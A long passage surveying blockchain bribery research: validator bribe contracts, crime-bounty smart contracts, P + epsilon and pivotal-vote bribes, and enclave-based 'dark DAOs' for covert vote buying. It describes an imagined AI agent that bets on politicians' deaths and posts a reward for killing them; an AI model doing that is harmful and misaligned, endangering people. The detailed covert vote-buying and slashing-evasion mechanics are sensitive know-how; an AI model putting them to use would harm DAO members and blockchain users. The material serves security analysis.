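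- HistoryRevisionCon pays miners to rewrite part of the ledger. Before paying, it checks that the new branch starts at the agreed block and that other contracts on it are in the state the briber wants.
- GoldfingerCon runs on Ethereum and pays Bitcoin miners to produce empty blocks, which would make Bitcoin useless for payments. Checking that a block was empty cost about $0.50.

Miners had a reason to refuse bribes, since an attack might lower the value of the coin they earned, and of the bribe too if the briber paid in that coin. McCorry and his co-authors thought this reason wouldn't always apply. For example, a bug had frozen more than 519,000 ether in a popular wallet. A contract could have offered miners a share of it for rewriting the blockchain's history to release the funds, and many Ethereum users might have approved.

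Most later designs still paid miners on one blockchain from a contract on another, which slowed payment and made proof harder. *BriDe Arbitrager* (2024) applied the idea to proof-of-stake Ethereum, with a contract that pays validators to help delay blocks. Proof of stake makes some new bribes possible because the list of active validators is on the ledger. PayToExit, for example, couldn't work on miners, since no contract can confirm that a miner has switched off a machine for good.

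### Would validators take the money?

The fork condition shows how large β has to be, but nobody has measured its actual value. It probably depends as much on what software validators run as on how greedy they are. In the PayToAttest attack, the honest block appears in the first four seconds of a slot and the committee votes in the remaining eight, which is too little time for a person to read an offer and respond. Each validator would need a program that watches for bribes and changes its vote automatically.

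Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect validators to install such programs if bribery becomes normal. More than 90% of validators already run an add-on called mev-boost, which lets them sell specialists the right to fill their blocks. Sarenche and colleagues say a similar add-on could carry an attacker's instructions to the voters. In their own attack, the proposer pays voters nothing and instead threatens to leave out the votes of those who disobey, which would cost them part of their reward.

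Large staking pools could coordinate to prevent either attack. PayToAttest fails if validators with 47% of the stake vote honestly, whatever the rest do. A pool that manages other people's coins also risks losing customers if they see it taking bribes of a few cents a vote.

*Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) cites earlier analyses that found many chances for validators to profit by skipping blocks, but no entity that had taken them. Validators missed about 0.95% of blocks on average, and misses were frequent in the first three slots of an epoch, when validators have less time to react to being chosen. Validators might still accept a bribe, because a contract would do most of the work of planning and carrying out a strategy, which each validator would otherwise have to do alone.

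A validator's choice also depends on what the bribe pays for. Karakostas and colleagues compare bribes paid for following instructions with bribes paid only if the attack succeeds. With the first type, accepting is profitable even when everyone else is honest and the attack is sure to fail, so universal honesty is not an equilibrium. With the second, a validator who accepts alone gets nothing, so universal honesty is an equilibrium, but so is universal bribery. PayToAttest pays for a signature, so it is of the first, more dangerous type. Other designs promise a bribe that the briber owes only if the attack fails.

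Slashing can restore honesty as an equilibrium when the network can identify and punish the act. But Karakostas and colleagues also found that it works less well against the most destructive attacks. Suppose a validator who takes a bribe loses a deposit of 10 coins, worth $1 each. If the price holds, the bribe has to exceed $10. If everyone else has already accepted bribes and the attack will cut the price to 20 cents, the deposit will soon be worth only $2, and one honest validator can't prevent the fall. A briber who pays in dollars can then bribe that validator for a little over $2.

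Slashing also depends on the validators themselves, because the penalty is a transaction that one of them has to put in a block. *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) describes a contract in which validators register their willingness to approve two conflicting versions of the ledger. If enough register by the deadline, they carry out the attack and keep slashing transactions out of blocks until they have withdrawn their stake. Otherwise, nobody has signed anything that the network can punish. Nobody needs a bribe, because the contract only helps willing validators find one another.

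Chung and Liu-Zhang call their construction idealized. It needs a larger coalition than creating conflicting ledgers requires, and it doesn't account for any fall in the coin's price. It also covers only automatic penalties, so the rest of the community could still abandon the attackers' version of the ledger or take them to court.

### Paying for crimes outside the chain

In 2016 Ari Juels, who co-wrote the 2018 vote-buying essay, joined Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi in asking what would happen if people used contracts to pay for crimes. They called these "criminal smart contracts" and required each one to be a fair exchange of money for the agreed crime.

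The three kinds of crime studied differ greatly in how easily a contract can verify them. The theft of a cryptographic key is the easiest. Every secret key has a public counterpart, so a contract can test mathematically whether the thief has the right one. The buyer's main worry is that the victim will notice and replace the key.

Leaked secrets are harder for a contract to check. It can confirm that a seller has delivered the same file he committed to earlier, but the file may be forged or worthless. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, describes a partial solution in which an oracle could prove that a document came from a particular company's network without revealing who took it, and an AI model could then estimate its value. The survey warns that people could use the same method to pay for exposing a whistleblower or running a harassment campaign.

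A physical crime leaves no record on the ledger, so the claimant has to show both that it happened and that he was responsible. The 2016 proposal uses a "calling card", a distinctive detail that the criminal chooses beforehand. The survey illustrates it with a bounty for vandalising the Washington Monument. The vandal plans to attach a giant red balloon, and he first sends the contract a sealed message containing the words "red balloon". The seal hides the words and prevents him from changing them. After the news reports the stunt, he opens the message, and an oracle checks it against the reports. If the two match, he was probably the culprit, because few others could have predicted the detail.

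This proof is much weaker than a validator's signature. If the police keep the detail out of the news, the contract has nothing to compare it with. If the detail is too ordinary, a stranger might guess it. If someone gets a false story published, the contract could pay for a crime that never happened.

### What has appeared since 2016

Criminals adopted smart contracts quickly, but mostly for schemes that need no outside information. *Dissecting Ponzi schemes on Ethereum* (2017) examined 1,384 contracts with public code and found that about 10% were Ponzi schemes, which pay earlier investors with later investors' money. These schemes accounted for only about 0.05% of Ethereum's transactions. Ponzi schemes suit smart contracts because every payment happens on the ledger.

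Betting markets on deaths came closer to the 2016 proposal. In 2018 users of Augur, a newly launched prediction market on Ethereum, opened bets on whether certain public figures would die by a given date. Such a bet can work as a bounty, since anyone who is willing to cause the death can bet on it first. It also requires less proof, because the market needs to establish only that the person died, which the news will report, and not who was responsible. But this means the market can't reserve the money for a killer, and everyone who bet on the death gets paid even if the cause was natural.

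Bounties for physical crimes seem to have stayed hypothetical. In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, Marino and Juels (2025) imagine an AI agent that bets on politicians' deaths and then posts a reward for killing them. They point out that the contract can pay automatically only if it can verify that someone has met its conditions. In 2026, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* still listed such contracts as a future risk.

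### Why the oracle is the weak point

Most oracles report clear-cut data such as prices and match results. For a crime bounty, an oracle must judge messier evidence, such as whether a news story describes the agreed act. Language models can now make such judgements automatically. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o settled 1,660 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The model got 89.3% right overall and 99.7% on sports. People who answered questions for UMA, Polymarket's oracle, were right 98.2% of the time.

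GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are far stronger, so accuracy is probably becoming less of an obstacle. But a more accurate model can't make up for suppressed or faked evidence, and a large bounty gives people a reason to tamper with it.

Human judges don't remove this problem. After someone submits an answer to UMA, others have 48 hours to challenge it, and holders of UMA's token vote on disputes that reach the final stage. A contract that relies on UMA therefore relies on another token vote, which someone with enough money at stake could try to buy, much as hitmonlee.eth rented votes on Arbitrum.

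An oracle's operators can also refuse to answer. The question "Did the news mention a red balloon?" looks harmless on its own, so the survey suggests that an oracle should also examine the contract that sent it, since the code might show that a reward for vandalism depends on the answer. This check would block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. It can't stop a validator bribe like PayToAttest, which doesn't need an oracle because the proof is already on the ledger.

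Criminals could set up their own oracle that answers every question, but they would have to trust its operators, who would probably be anonymous and could take bribes from either side to lie.

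## Conditional bribes that cost almost nothing

Some oracles settle a question by vote and pay the people who vote with the majority. A voter who expects the others to tell the truth will therefore tell the truth too. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a way to corrupt such a vote at no cost, in which the briber promises to pay people who vote for his side only if that side loses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, credited the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

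Suppose 99 people vote on whether A or B is true, and the true answer is A. Each voter earns 10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber who wants B to win promises to pay 11 to everyone who votes B, but only if A wins.

| | If A wins | If B wins |
|---|---|---|
| She votes A | 10 | 0 |
| She votes B, without the promise | 0 | 10 |
| She votes B, with the promise | 11 | 10 |

A voter who expects A to win now gets 11 for voting B, against 10 for voting A. One who expects B to win gets 10 for voting B and nothing for voting A. So everybody votes B, B wins, and the briber owes nothing. Even people certain that the attack will fail have a reason to join it, because the briber pays them if it fails. The attack is named after the ordinary reward, P, and the small amount, epsilon, that the briber adds to it. By contrast, the validator contracts that Soóki-Tóth and colleagues built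 pay for the act itself, so the briber spends money even when the attack works.

The investor Warren Buffett imagined a similar offer years before the first blockchain, according to Bangor Daily News' *Congress vs. the billionaire*. In his example, an "eccentric billionaire" wants Congress to pass a bill limiting political donations. He promises that if the bill fails, he will give $1 billion to whichever party supplied more votes for it. Neither party wants the other to get the money, so the bill passes and the billionaire pays nothing. The newspaper objected that party leaders would keep the bill from coming to a vote. A conditional bribe therefore works best when nobody can prevent the vote.

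### The money behind the promise

The briber gains nothing by paying once A has won, so voters need a reason to believe he will pay. Buterin listed three ways to make the promise credible: a contract on Ethereum, the briber's reputation, or a trusted escrow provider. Only the contract works for a stranger whom nobody has reason to trust.

The contract must hold enough money for the worst case, a narrow defeat. If A wins by 50 votes to 49, the briber owes 49 × 11, or 539. If the contract held only 200, those 49 voters would get about 4 each, and each would have done better to vote A. A briber who locks up the full 539 gets it all back if B wins. At 5% annual interest, locking up the money for a week costs about 0.5, plus fees.

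Raising voters' stakes means the briber needs a larger fund, but it doesn't make a successful attack more expensive. Buterin credited Paul Sztorc with a design that takes a deposit from every voter and confiscates more of the minority's deposits the closer the vote is. If each minority voter loses 1,000 in a near tie, the briber has to promise each voter more than 1,010, and a promise of 1,011 requires a fund of 49,539. He gets the fund back if he wins, so the deposits stop only attackers who can't raise the money.

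Bitcoin miners face a similar choice, since a miner earns the block reward only on the branch that wins. The reward was 25 bitcoin in 2015, and Buterin calculated that a promise of 25.01 for mining on the attacker's branch, payable if that branch lost, would persuade miners to switch. The size of the fund the attacker needed would depend on the reward and the length of the branch, regardless of the cost of the mining machines. Buterin noted that Bitcoin had survived anyway, perhaps because there were enough altruistic miners that attackers couldn't be sure of success.

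### Voters who care about the result

The oracle's voters care only about their pay, but members of a DAO or a legislature usually care who wins. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows that an outsider can still control a committee at no cost if he can pay more for a pivotal vote, one that changes the result, than for other votes.

A working-paper version, Dal Bó (2004), gives the example of three neighbours voting on a developer's plan to buy their shared green space for very little and build houses on it. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, plus full compensation if that vote proves decisive. Each does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. All three vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and the developer pays only three pennies in bribes.

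In a larger case, 101 people each value a Yes result at +10 and a No result at −10. The briber wants No, and pays 21 for a pivotal No vote and 1 for any other No vote.

| How the other 100 people vote | She votes Yes | She votes No |
|---|---|---|
| Yes wins whatever she does | 10 | 10 + 1 = 11 |
| They split 50–50, so she decides | 10 | −10 + 21 = 11 |
| No wins whatever she does | −10 | −10 + 1 = −9 |

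Voting No leaves a voter better off by 1 in every row, so all 101 vote No. Nobody is pivotal, so the briber pays only 101 in total. Each voter ends up with −9 instead of 10, so together they lose 1,919.

The briber would owe the most, 1,071, if No won by 51 to 50, because each of the 51 No votes would then be pivotal and cost him 21. Paying a bonus of 0.01 instead of 1 would cut his actual bill to about 1, but he would still need a fund of about 1,021.

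An ordinary bribe of 21 each to 51 voters would also take 1,071, but the briber would spend all of it. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) uses this price for changing a vote, which is slightly more than twice what the result is worth to the voter. Making the large payment conditional turns most of that expense into a deposit that the briber expects to get back.

To do this, the contract has to see how each person voted. Dal Bó found that if a secret ballot forces the briber to pay according to the result alone, the briber must fully compensate a bare majority, which would cost about 1,020 in this case. The cost is the same if the briber can see the votes but can't offer extra for decisive ones.

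A P + epsilon briber owes the most after a narrow defeat, whereas a briber who pays extra for pivotal votes owes the most after a narrow victory. Having already won, the second briber could save 1,071 by breaking his word, so he needs escrow too. Dal Bó assumed that the briber keeps his promises, for example because a corporation that lobbies one legislature after another wants a reputation for paying. A smart contract can make someone who bribes only once just as credible.

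### Why many small voters can be cheaper than one large one

If one person held all 101 stakes, a No result would cost her 2,020, so the briber would have to pay her more than that. When 101 people share the decision, their combined loss is the same, but each can tell herself that her vote won't change the result.

Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, applied this reasoning to miners. In an earlier estimate, the economist Eric Budish assumed that a briber must cover everything a miner would lose if the attack destroyed the currency. Newman argued that the briber has to cover only the expected loss caused by the miner's own participation, which is her total loss multiplied by the chance that she decides the result.

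Suppose a successful attack would cost miners $1 billion in future income, and each miner's chance of deciding the result equals her share of the mining power.

| Number of equal miners | Loss to each if the attack succeeds | Chance of deciding it | Bribe to each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 million | 10% | $10 million | $100 million |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 0.1% | $1,000 | $1 million |

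With a hundred times as many miners, the total bribe is a hundredth as large. The briber also has to replace the income miners give up during the attack, but that is usually much smaller. If he can convince everyone that the attack is bound to succeed, the bribes in the table fall to zero.

Newman then estimated the cost of rewriting about a day of Bitcoin's history. He assumed that miners with 60% of the power would take bribes and that each had at most 5%. The expected cost was about $310 million at 2023 prices, but in the worst case the briber could owe about $60 billion. Paying every miner for their full loss would cost about $25 billion on the same assumptions. An attacker who had to lock up the worst-case amount in advance would therefore need more than twice as much money as he would to pay miners' full losses, although he would almost certainly get most of it back. Newman suggested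 that the attacker might insure against the worst case, but a willing insurer seems hard to find.

Small participants aren't always cheap to bribe. Newman considered Ethereum much safer than Bitcoin from short attacks of this kind, because slashing takes a validator's stake even if her vote made no difference, and the briber must cover the full loss.

The cost of bribery also depends on the rule for reaching a decision. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (2026) analyses a system in which any one of *n* nodes can stop an attack by raising an alarm. A node that raises it alone earns λ(*n* − 1) + *c*, which is λ for each of the other nodes plus a fixed sum *c*. To make silence the best choice in every case, the briber has to offer each node at least that much. If λ is $10 and *c* is $5, bribing ten nodes costs $95 each, or $950 in total, and bribing a hundred costs $995 each, or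 $99,500 in total. Dal Bó's scheme also stops being free if the briber needs a unanimous vote. If No needed all 101 votes in the earlier example, every No vote would be pivotal and the briber would have to pay 2,121 in total.

A briber who faces many small voters also has to reach more people. Austgen and colleagues proved that as a DAO becomes more decentralized, a briber can succeed only on a large scale, which makes secret recruitment more valuable to him. Giving small accounts extra weight, as quadratic voting does, can make bribery more or less expensive. According to *Voting-Bloc Entropy*, small holders who care about the result become more expensive to bribe because their votes are more likely to decide it. If they don't care, their votes stay cheap but count for more, so the total cost of bribery can fall.

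### What the voters have to believe and want

Some voters will refuse any bribe. If 51 of the 101 voters refuse, Yes wins and the briber pays the other 50 voters 1 each, or 50 in total. With a P + epsilon bribe, the briber would owe them 11 each, or 550.

Voters may also dislike casting a particular vote, whatever its effect on the result. Suppose each of the 101 voters would need 5 to offset the guilt or embarrassment of voting No. The briber then has to offer 6 for an ordinary No vote and 26 for a pivotal one, and his total bill rises to 606. Dal Bó used this to explain why legislatures often vote in public while citizens vote in secret. Constituents can punish a legislator for a bad vote, but hardly anyone would hold an ordinary citizen to account, so public voting in a general election would mostly help the briber.

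Dal Bó's scheme works even if the briber approaches each voter privately. Voting No is best for her whatever the others do, so she needs to know and trust only her own offer. But the briber still has to reach a majority, since anyone who hasn't heard from him votes as before. The cheapest strategy found in *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019) does rely on publicity. The briber publicly offers small sums to a large majority, and each member accepts because she expects the proposal to pass without her.

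The claim that voting B is always best also has an exception. In the LessWrong post *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)*, DanielVarga (2015) considered 99 voters who each lose 1 if B wins. A commenter pointed out that 50 votes for A and 49 for B is an equilibrium. An A voter who switched would make B win and get 9 instead of 10, and a B voter who switched would get 10 instead of 11. The briber would lose and owe 539. Buterin replied that real voters are too confused and too badly synchronized to hold such an exact balance. A worried briber could also add a bonus for pivotal votes.

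### Could voters take the money and still win?

Voters could aim for a narrow win for A. With 50 votes for A and 49 for B, they would collect 1,039 in total, compared with 990 if everyone voted A. Since nobody wants to be one of the 50, Buterin considered having each voter choose B with 40% probability, in which case A would still win about 98% of the time.

He thought the plan would fail. While A is almost sure to win, a voter gets about 11 by voting B and 10 by voting A, so she does better to vote B every time than 40% of the time. Everyone else has the same incentive, so B wins.

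In the LessWrong discussion, Buterin agreed that the plan would work for people who assume that everyone else will reason exactly as they do. Such people should vote B slightly less than half the time. Strangers have little reason to assume that others will reason as they do, but they could bind themselves with their own contract. Buterin left open whether someone would find a working scheme of this kind.

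### Paying for obedience, success or failure

Karakostas and colleagues compared bribes that pay for obedience with bribes that pay only for success, and P + epsilon is a third kind. The first two rows below show their results, and the third shows the oracle example.

| The briber pays | Is it an equilibrium if all are honest? | If all take the bribe? | If some take it but the attack fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
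| For obedience | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only if the attack succeeds | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Only if the attack fails | No | Yes | Only at an exact split |

The first two rows assume that no single validator is large enough to carry out or block the attack alone. Under payment for success, Karakostas and colleagues also found an equilibrium in which every validator stops taking part.

The mixed outcome in the first row depends on the price of the coin. Suppose ten validators each hold a tenth of the stake, with each share worth $1,000, and an attack needs a third of the stake and would cut the coin's price by 80%. The briber offers each validator $100 to obey. If three accept, the attack fails and they keep both the bribe and the full value of their coins. A fourth would make the attack succeed and lose $800 to gain $100, so she refuses. But if all ten accept, no validator can prevent the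 price drop by refusing alone, so each still does better by taking the bribe.

A briber takes the least risk by paying only if the attack succeeds, since he loses nothing if it fails. P + epsilon puts more money at risk, but it gives a validator a reason to accept even when she expects the others to stay honest, so it is more dangerous to a system whose validators start out honest.

### Rival bribers

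People who would lose if B won can also make a conditional offer. Suppose the first briber offers 11 to everyone who votes B, payable only if A wins, and a rival offers 20 to everyone who votes A, payable only if B wins. Each voter then wants to be on the losing side. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes this as an auction in which the briber whose side wins pays nothing and the other pays up to about half the voters. The first briber could owe as much as 539, and the rival 980.

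The post suggests that people would choose between the sides in proportion to the bribes, here voting A about 65% of the time. But with 99 voters, A would then win almost every time, so voting B would pay better. Voters are indifferent only when A is about ten times as likely to win as B, which happens if each votes A about 56% of the time. Votes are therefore close, and the loser usually pays a large part of the maximum.

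A bidding war makes the attack risky but doesn't ensure a true answer. The winner pays nothing, so the advantage goes to whoever can lock up more money, even if the other side has more at stake. Voters who are honest or haven't heard about either bribe help the defender somewhat. The post also argues that an attacker who can't tell whether a richer opponent will appear may decide not to start.

Sometimes nobody will oppose the briber. Buterin's Bitcoin attacker steals from many people at once, so no single victim has enough reason to pay for a defence. Dal Bó found that a briber can no longer control a committee for free when rivals can bid, but sometimes still can if rivals must pay even a little to enter the contest. Newman thought that large miners or the intended victims might pay others to stay honest, which could be enough in some cases.

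According to a reply to the forum post, both sides made shareholders offers of this kind in the corporate takeover case *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum*. The reply also describes a counterattack that needs no second briber. If voters on the winning side split a fixed reward and the losers can appeal, some voters gain by forcing an appeal. They hope the attacker will run out of money for the next round, lose, and have to pay them.

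### Repeated votes and a live test

Dal Bó's voters can't defeat the scheme by talking to each other, because each still does best by taking the bribe. They need binding contracts among themselves or repeated dealings, in which they can punish anyone who takes the bribe. Repeated dealings can also help the briber, who can build a reputation for paying.

Buterin considered an oracle in which each round of voters decides who earned the reward in the round before. A briber could corrupt thousands of these rounds for little more than the cost of corrupting one. He would corrupt one distant round by paying everyone, whoever won. Voters in the round before would expect this and go along with him, and so would those in each earlier round.

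Kleros, a blockchain court, faced real P + epsilon attacks in a pilot where jurors decided whether images showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu from an internet meme. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* reports "a fair amount of resistance" to the attacks. Jurors lost a deposit if they disagreed with the final outcome, and cases could be appealed, so the attackers had more obstacles than in Buterin's basic game. The juries were also small, with three votes in the first round and seven in the second. The attack should work best in a large electorate, where a voter can take the bribe believing that her vote won't matter.

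## Hidden vote buying with secure hardware: dark DAOs

A briber who needs thousands of small voters has to recruit them without warning his opponents. An open contract can pay any number of strangers, but anyone can see how many votes it has bought. In their 2018 essay for Hacking Distributed, Daian and his co-authors proposed running the vote buying inside enclaves, protected parts of a processor whose contents even the processor's owner can't read. They called the result a dark DAO, "a decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely".

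Austgen and colleagues built the first working dark DAO in 2023. They extended the term to cover attacks on any system of credentials and defined a dark DAO by three properties. Opacity means nobody who studies the blockchain can tell which voters are its members or how many there are. Fair exchange means the seller gets the money if and only if the buyer gets the vote. Bounded scope means the seller gives up only the agreed vote and the usual transaction fees.

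Suppose a DAO member holds $5,000 in tokens and a briber offers her $5 for one vote. Without bounded scope, she might have to give him the secret key to her account, and he could take the tokens as well as the vote. Without fair exchange, he could use her vote without paying, or she could take the $5 and change her vote before the poll closed. Without opacity, the bribe could fail even if both kept their word, because other members could count the bought votes and gather enough opposing votes to defeat them, much as delegates on Arbitrum did to blockful.

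### A key that its owner never sees

Anyone who knows an account's secret key can sign anything on its behalf. A seller who keeps her key can therefore vote again, and a buyer who gets it can steal her assets. Key encumbrance avoids both problems by having a program in an enclave hold the key, without revealing it to either party, and sign only what each is entitled to.

In the 2018 design, each seller ran such a program on her own processor, and the buyers ran a network of enclaves that kept track of the sellers. Daian and his co-authors had Intel's enclaves in mind, and they noted that the software would need a licence from Intel, which was unlikely to license malicious software. The 2023 prototype instead uses Oasis Sapphire, a blockchain that runs entirely inside enclaves. Anyone who can write an ordinary smart contract can use it without knowing how the hardware works.

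The prototype buys votes on Snapshot, a website where DAO members vote by sending signed messages. In 2023 Snapshot had more than 28,000 voting spaces, usually one for each DAO. A sale takes five steps:

1. The seller asks the wallet contract for a new account. The contract generates the secret key inside the enclave and tells her only the account's public address.
2. She moves her DAO tokens there. Whenever she wants to make a payment, she asks the contract to sign it and proves who she is with an ordinary account.
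3. She enrols in a policy that covers all Snapshot messages. From then on, she has to unlock each proposal before she can vote on it.
4. A briber deposits money and specifies the vote he wants. Instead of unlocking that proposal for herself, the seller assigns it to the dark DAO, which pays her.
5. The briber asks for a signed vote. The contract signs the vote he paid for and nothing else, and the seller can no longer sign any vote on that proposal.

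She keeps her coins and all her other votes. She can usually sell her tokens the next day, because Snapshot typically counts the tokens an account held when the proposal appeared.

That rule also restricts the briber. An existing account can't join, because its owner already knows the key, so a seller has to move her tokens to a new account. If she moves them after the proposal appears, the new account can't vote on it. The briber can therefore buy votes only from people who joined before the proposal appeared, when they didn't yet know which vote they would be selling.

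*Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) turned the wallet into a general tool for renting, sharing or pooling whatever an account holds. The wallet's main rule is that only one person controls an asset at any given time, so an owner can't sell the same vote to two bribers or take back a sold right before it expires.

The researchers tested the idea on a soulbound token, a digital badge that its holder can't transfer. Flashbots, a blockchain company, had issued such badges to its employees and agreed to send one to an account whose key nobody knew. The researchers discussed with Flashbots how this account could rent out the badge, but then gave the key to a real employee instead.

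### Votes signed in advance

A signed vote is only a message, so a seller can save one for later. Suppose a DAO's ballots say only "I vote for Alice". Before enrolling in the voting policy, a seller signs one of these ballots and saves it. She then sells her vote to a supporter of Bob, waits for the contract to vote for Bob, and submits the saved ballot. If the DAO counts each member's latest vote, her vote goes to Alice even though the briber paid for it.

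The enclave can't retract a message it has already signed, so the policy has to make sure that no such message exists. Either the policy applies from the moment the key is created, or each ballot has to contain something the seller couldn't have known before she enrolled. Snapshot ballots do, because each includes a code computed from the proposal's exact wording and the time it appeared. A wallet could also record every message it signs, but its owner would then pay a fee for each signature.

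Transfers signed in advance cause a similar problem. An owner could sign a transfer of a token, rent the token to someone else, and then send the transfer. Ethereum numbers each account's transactions in order and accepts only one for each number, so the *Liquefaction* wallet signs only for the next number. It moves on when someone proves that the transaction has gone through. A person whose rights have expired can therefore send at most one leftover transaction. This precaution slows transactions. In tests by Austgen and colleagues, each one took an average of 49 seconds if the wallet relied on Ethereum's latest block, and more than 17 minutes if it waited until the block was final.

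### What a sale costs

Austgen and colleagues measured the prototype's fees on Sapphire at October 2023 prices.

| Step | How often | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seller creates the account | Once | $0.00123 |
| Seller enrols in the voting policy | Once | $0.00075 |
| Seller enters the dark DAO | Every sale | $0.00086 |
| Seller claims the payment | Every sale | $0.00044 |
| Someone sets up the voting policy | Once for all users | $0.01314 |
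| Briber sets up the dark DAO contract | Every proposal | $0.00873 |

The seller's four transactions cost her 0.328 cents in total. Later sales from the same account cost about 0.13 cents each, so she could profit from a bribe of one cent.

But these figures leave out the cost of moving her tokens to the new account, which she has to do on Ethereum. The same researchers put such a transfer at $1.42, more than 400 times the total on Sapphire. She pays it only once, but it makes a single tiny bribe unattractive to anyone who hasn't already joined.

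### The Lite version, which separates votes from ownership

A new account and an unfamiliar blockchain would put off many sellers, so Austgen and colleagues built a second prototype, the Dark DAO Lite. It splits each DAO token into a new token, called a DD token, which carries ownership and a share of any bribes, and a vote, which goes into a pool that the contract auctions.

A DAO token holder deposits tokens in an account that the contract controls and receives the same number of DD tokens, which anyone can trade on ordinary exchanges. When a proposal appears, bribers bid for the votes of the pooled DAO tokens, and the winner gets signed votes from every account in the pool. Anyone holding DD tokens can return them at any time for the same number of DAO tokens plus a share of the auction proceeds. If the pool contains a million tokens and an auction raises $5,000, each DD token gains half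 a cent.

People who never vote have reason to prefer a DD token to the original token. VOTECOIN, the receipt token in the 2018 contract, offered them something similar but committed their ether to a yes vote in one poll. DD tokens stay in circulation across proposals, and the highest bidder decides how to cast each vote.

Converting tokens into DD tokens costs about $4.16 in fees, and converting them back costs about $3.63. Conversion also takes some technical knowledge, so the researchers expected traders to do it and sell the DD tokens to everyone else.

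The Lite version gives up much of the secrecy. The number of DD tokens is public, so opponents know how many votes a briber could buy and can hold that many votes in reserve. Redeeming tokens also exposes accounts, because the redeemer may receive tokens that someone else deposited. If the contract paid out the newest deposits first, an investigator could deposit one token, wait for the next depositor, redeem the token to learn that person's deposit address, and start again. To prevent this, the prototype pays out the oldest deposits first. The researchers also suggested locking deposits for a time, which would force an investigator to tie up more money.

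An investigator could find the accounts more cheaply by starting an auction for votes on an imaginary proposal, because the prototype doesn't check that the proposal exists. Nobody else would have a reason to bid, so the investigator might win for almost nothing. The winner can then read the address of every account from the signed votes. Submitting the votes through another enclave, without showing them to the buyer, would prevent this.

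### Borrowing other people's identities

Quadratic voting gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens, which reduces the influence of large holders. A holder with 256 tokens gets 16 votes. If she spread the tokens over 64 accounts, each would hold 4 tokens and get 2 votes, for a total of 128. DAOs that use quadratic voting therefore need identity checks to stop one person from opening many accounts.

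A dark DAO gets around these checks by using real people's accounts. The large holder keeps 4 tokens, lends 4 to each of 63 members who have passed the check, and pays them for their votes. The encumbered keys ensure that the members vote as agreed and return the tokens. This multiplies her voting weight by 8 without her buying more tokens.

Dividing tokens equally among *m* accounts multiplies their weight by √*m*. A buyer who puts one token in her own account and one in each of 255 sellers' accounts would have 256 votes, which cancels the effect of the square root. This assumes that the sellers' accounts start empty. Adding 4 tokens to an account that already holds 12 raises its weight from about 3.5 to 4, a gain of about half a vote. A buyer who also controls the seller's original votes gets all 4 votes.

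People could sell other privileges in the same way. Privacy pools hide each member's cryptocurrency payments among those of other members, and a pool may admit only people who can prove they aren't on a sanctions list. A member could set up her account so that, when money arrives from a certain address, a sanctioned person controls 99% of it and she keeps 1%. Daian and his co-authors imagined a dark DAO that pays people a small sum up front for the right to collect their basic income.

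### Cartels without a briber

Members of a dark DAO can also make money by damaging the DAO they vote in. They short its token, which means borrowing tokens and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. Then they vote for something harmful, buy the tokens back once the price falls, and divide the profit.

Suppose the members need 100,000 tokens of their own to win the vote, at $10 each, and they short another 400,000. If the vote drives the price down to $7, every other holder loses 30%. The members lose $300,000 on the tokens they own but gain $1.2 million on the ones they shorted, for a profit of $900,000 before fees.

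This plan depends on secrecy, because a visible build-up of members would lower the price before they could sell. Hacking Distributed described a version called the Fishy DAO, which recruits until it reaches a hidden threshold and then signals its members to short the token. Members can check that the signal is genuine, but they can also forge signals that look real to outsiders, so outsiders can't rely on a leaked one. If the Fishy DAO never reaches the threshold, it refunds its members and disappears.

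The signal is probably the plan's weak point. An enclave can keep the plan secret until the signal goes out, but it can't control what members do with their other money. Each member then gains by immediately shorting more than her share, and these sales would push the price down before the others had finished shorting.

Hidden thresholds could also help people steal from a shared treasury. Suppose any five of nine managers can move the money. *Liquefaction* outlines a scheme in which each manager who is willing to steal tells an enclave program privately. If five do so, the program combines their signatures and takes the money. If fewer do, nobody finds out who they were. Normally a conspirator has to risk being the first to suggest the crime, and the program removes that risk.

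### How many people a briber has to reach

In 2023 Austgen and colleagues didn't consider dark DAOs a current threat. They argued that a few large holders controlled the vote in most DAOs, so a briber could approach those holders directly. To make this argument precise, they introduced voting-bloc entropy, a measure of decentralization based on what voters want.

The calculation first groups everyone who wants the same results into a bloc. In the simplest version, the score is −log₂ *s*, where *s* is the largest bloc's share of the tokens. The score is 0.32 if that bloc holds 80% of the tokens, 1 if it holds 50%, and 2 if it holds 25%. A large holder who spreads her tokens over a hundred accounts doesn't change the score, because all the accounts fall in the same bloc.

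Suppose a DAO has a million tokens and a briber belongs to the largest bloc. To guarantee a win, he has to buy votes until his bloc has more than 500,000. If the bloc already holds 450,000, he needs just over 50,000 more and might get them from one or two people. If it holds only 50,000, he needs just over 450,000 more, perhaps from thousands of people. A briber therefore has to reach more voters as a DAO becomes more decentralized, though the bribes needn't cost more in total. A dark DAO would also make it easier to recruit enough voters for Dal Bó's pivotal bribes.

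The score treats people who don't vote as a single bloc, which the researchers call the inactivity whale, so delegating votes to a few people can make a DAO more decentralized. If inactive holders own 60% of the tokens, the score is 0.74. If they delegate equally to three people with different views, and no other bloc holds more than 20%, the score rises to 2.32.

But inactive holders also weaken the argument that concentration makes dark DAOs unnecessary. A briber would have to recruit them one by one, yet a DAO in which they own 60% of the tokens gets a low score, as if one large holder controlled it. Inactive holders also have the least reason to refuse a bribe, so such a DAO could be a good target even though the score classes it as centralized.

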